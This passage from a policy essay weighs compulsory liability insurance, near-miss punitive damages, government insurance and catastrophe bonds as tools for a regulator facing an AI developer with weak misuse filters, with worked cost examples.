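Liability insurance pays only when the insured firm is liable. If criminals used D's model to rob a company and no court would hold D responsible, D's insurer would owe nothing and would have little reason to care about the filters. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) therefore warned Californian policymakers that insurance probably won't work without liability. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have made some developers liable for harm from their models, but the governor vetoed it.

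Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has developed the most detailed proposal of this kind. His *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* discusses compulsory liability insurance for training and deploying advanced AI systems. According to the Berkman Klein Center's announcement of his talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, the amount of insurance required would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, and developers would be strictly liable, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness.

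That still leaves harms too large for the developer to pay for. Weil would address these by having courts award punitive damages for "near misses", smaller incidents that could have become catastrophes. Suppose attackers use D's model to disable one hospital's computers and cause $20 million of damage. Experts testify that the same weakness had a 1-in-1,000 chance of leading to a $500 billion attack, far more than D could pay. The court would add $500 million in punitive damages to the $20 million. If the experts put the chance at 1 in 10,000, it would add $50 million.

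The advantage is that D pays for the risk of a catastrophe while it still can. If D's insurance policy covered punitive damages, the insurer would also have to consider that risk when setting the premium. But the size of the award depends on the same kind of guess as the size of a bond. Weil acknowledges "a formidable epistemic challenge" in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI.

American courts would also have to change their rules. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of the argument, notes that courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness and have never based them on harm that didn't occur. The threat of such damages could also lead D to prevent embarrassing small incidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil would therefore make the award depend heavily on how closely the incident is connected to the risk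 of catastrophe, so that D gains most from repairs that reduce both.

Timing is the greater difficulty for a regulator that has just rejected D's risk report. Courts award punitive damages only after an incident, and some dangers may come without warning. The insurance requirement is the only one of Weil's ideas that could take effect on the day the regulator finds the shortfall.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government provide the insurance instead. Developers would have to pay a fee based on their risk, as judged by a survey of experts, including the developers' own. A scoring method would reward honest answers. Much like an add-on, the fee could rise by any amount when the experts' view of D worsened. Unlike a private insurer, the government could also pay for a very large loss, although taxpayers would bear whatever the fees didn't cover. But honest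 experts can still be wrong, and they have few past disasters to learn from.

### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already pass some of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors through catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes similar bonds for AI and suggests that regulators could make a minimum amount of them a condition of a developer's licence.

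A catastrophe bond puts investors' money at risk instead of the firm's. Investors pay, say, $500 million into a separate legal entity, which keeps it in safe assets, and D pays them a yearly return. If a defined disaster happens, some or all of the money pays for the damage and the investors lose that amount. Otherwise, they get their money back when the bond ends.

AI Frontiers assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand four to six times that, a further 8% to 12%, for bearing the uncertainty. D would therefore pay 10% to 14% of the cover each year. Per dollar insured, that is roughly 45 to 65 times the price of the first layer of nuclear cover. If five developers each spent $10 million a year, together they could support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. According to AI Frontiers, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion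 within years, which is still at most 5% of a $100 billion loss.

The closest thing to a capital add-on in this proposal is a surcharge. An independent index would score each developer's safety practices, and a worse score would raise its yearly payment. On $500 million of cover, each extra percentage point would cost D $5 million a year, and the payment would fall again if a repair improved D's score. Somebody would have to decide how much each practice counts, a problem Mehta's metrics also had.

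The bond also needs a trigger for releasing the money. A court award of damages would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a set amount of resources, would release the money sooner, but might not match the harm. A trigger based on total AI losses across the industry would avoid arguments about who was responsible, but D's own failings would then have less effect on what it pays.

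Supporters argue that bond sales would show what investors think of the risk. If nobody bought D's bonds at a plausible price, the danger might be greater than D claimed. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) is sceptical, because developers know much more than investors do. It says catastrophe bonds can't replace setting standards, assessing risks and auditing firms. This seems right. Investors who couldn't judge D's filters might refuse to buy whether the filters were good or bad, so a failed sale would be weak evidence that D had understated the danger. They might also dislike the bonds because a disaster that triggered them would probably lower the value of their technology shares too.

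### Would insurers be good inspectors?

The strongest argument for compulsory insurance is that it brings in an outsider who loses money if D's risk report is wrong. The licensed verifier in the FRONTIER Act could lose its licence for a bad judgement, but an insurer would have to pay claims. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* compares this with car insurance, where insurers have good reason to price risk accurately because they pay for crashes. American car insurers also fund an institute whose crash-test ratings have influenced vehicle design for decades.

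In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) expects insurers of rare AI disasters to model the causes of accidents, monitor their customers, advise them on prevention and lobby for stricter rules. Trout bases this expectation partly on nuclear insurance, and does not treat insurance as a substitute for regulation.

Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) draws on it to argue that liability may not be the best way to make AI safer. CSIS, which favours AI insurance, credits cyber insurers with determining what companies did about security in practice. But even CSIS says that the market took about 20 years to mature and that insurers never learned to verify customers' protections. If insurers can't check whether a bank has installed its security updates, they will find it hard to check D's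 misuse filters.

A policy's limit also weakens an insurer's incentive to prevent the worst cases. An insurer with a $500 million limit loses the same amount whether an attack does $1 billion of damage or $100 billion. It has a financial reason to make attacks less frequent, but none to reduce damage beyond the limit, and regulators worry most about the largest attacks.

Insurance can even make D less careful, since the insurer will pay for part of the harm. Insurers usually respond by making the customer pay the first part of each loss and by charging more for weak controls, but both measures depend on the insurer being able to see the controls. Some of those who promise better inspection also have a financial interest in the market. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* says that frontier AI lacks sophisticated risk models, and names the Artificial Intelligence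 Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, among the firms building them.

A regulator could solve part of the problem by sharing its test results with D's insurer, or by making D give the insurer the same access as outside evaluators. The insurer would then put a price on other people's judgement about safety. That would be useful because, even if D disputed the regulator's grade, it would have to explain a doubled premium to its shareholders.

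### Who can afford it?

A $1 billion bond that costs 6% a year to hold would cost D $60 million a year, or 0.3% of its $20 billion revenue. For a rival with $1 billion in revenue, the same bond would cost 6% of revenue. Smith (2022), in *Can environmental bonds manage policy-induced risks?*, observes that a large enough bond, held for long enough, affects who has the resources to carry out the activity. A delayed release, by contrast, costs the large developer more.

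The regulator could set the bond as a share of revenue, but if the rival's model is as dangerous as D's, its victims would need just as much money. Weil's proposal to link the amount to dangerous capabilities is better, since it spares small developers whose models can do little harm. A small developer with a dangerous model would still struggle to pay, but that may be the right result if it couldn't compensate its victims.

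### Developer D's bond

In the minor case, the regulator could make D deposit $10 million. The regulator would return the money once D had tested its filters against the newer tricks. If D missed the 30-day deadline, it would lose $1 million for each further day. The return of the bond would depend on the repair, so nobody would have to agree on a probability of harm. The bond would work much like a daily fine, except that the regulator would already hold the money.

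In the material case, insurance could do some good, because money can repair most of the damage. Suppose D already has $300 million of cover and the regulator requires $500 million. At an annual premium of 10% to 14% of cover, the extra $200 million would cost D $20 million to $28 million a year. If D were liable for $120 million a year in damage caused by the weak filters, the extra cover could pay for more than a year and a half of it.

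But even $28 million a year is a very small expense for D. Refusing all security work would cost it nearly $1 billion a year and would stop much of the misuse. The regulator should therefore order the refusal and also require the insurance, to pay for any harm that still occurs.

Money is the wrong remedy in the serious case. A full $100 billion could rebuild a power network and pay a hospital's bills, but it could not bring back patients who died while the hospital's systems were down. A bond is also meant to prevent harm by making D afraid of losing it, but that works only if D knows how to reduce the danger, and here it doesn't. A very large bond might persuade D not to release the model, but an order to keep it off the market would be more certain to prevent its release.
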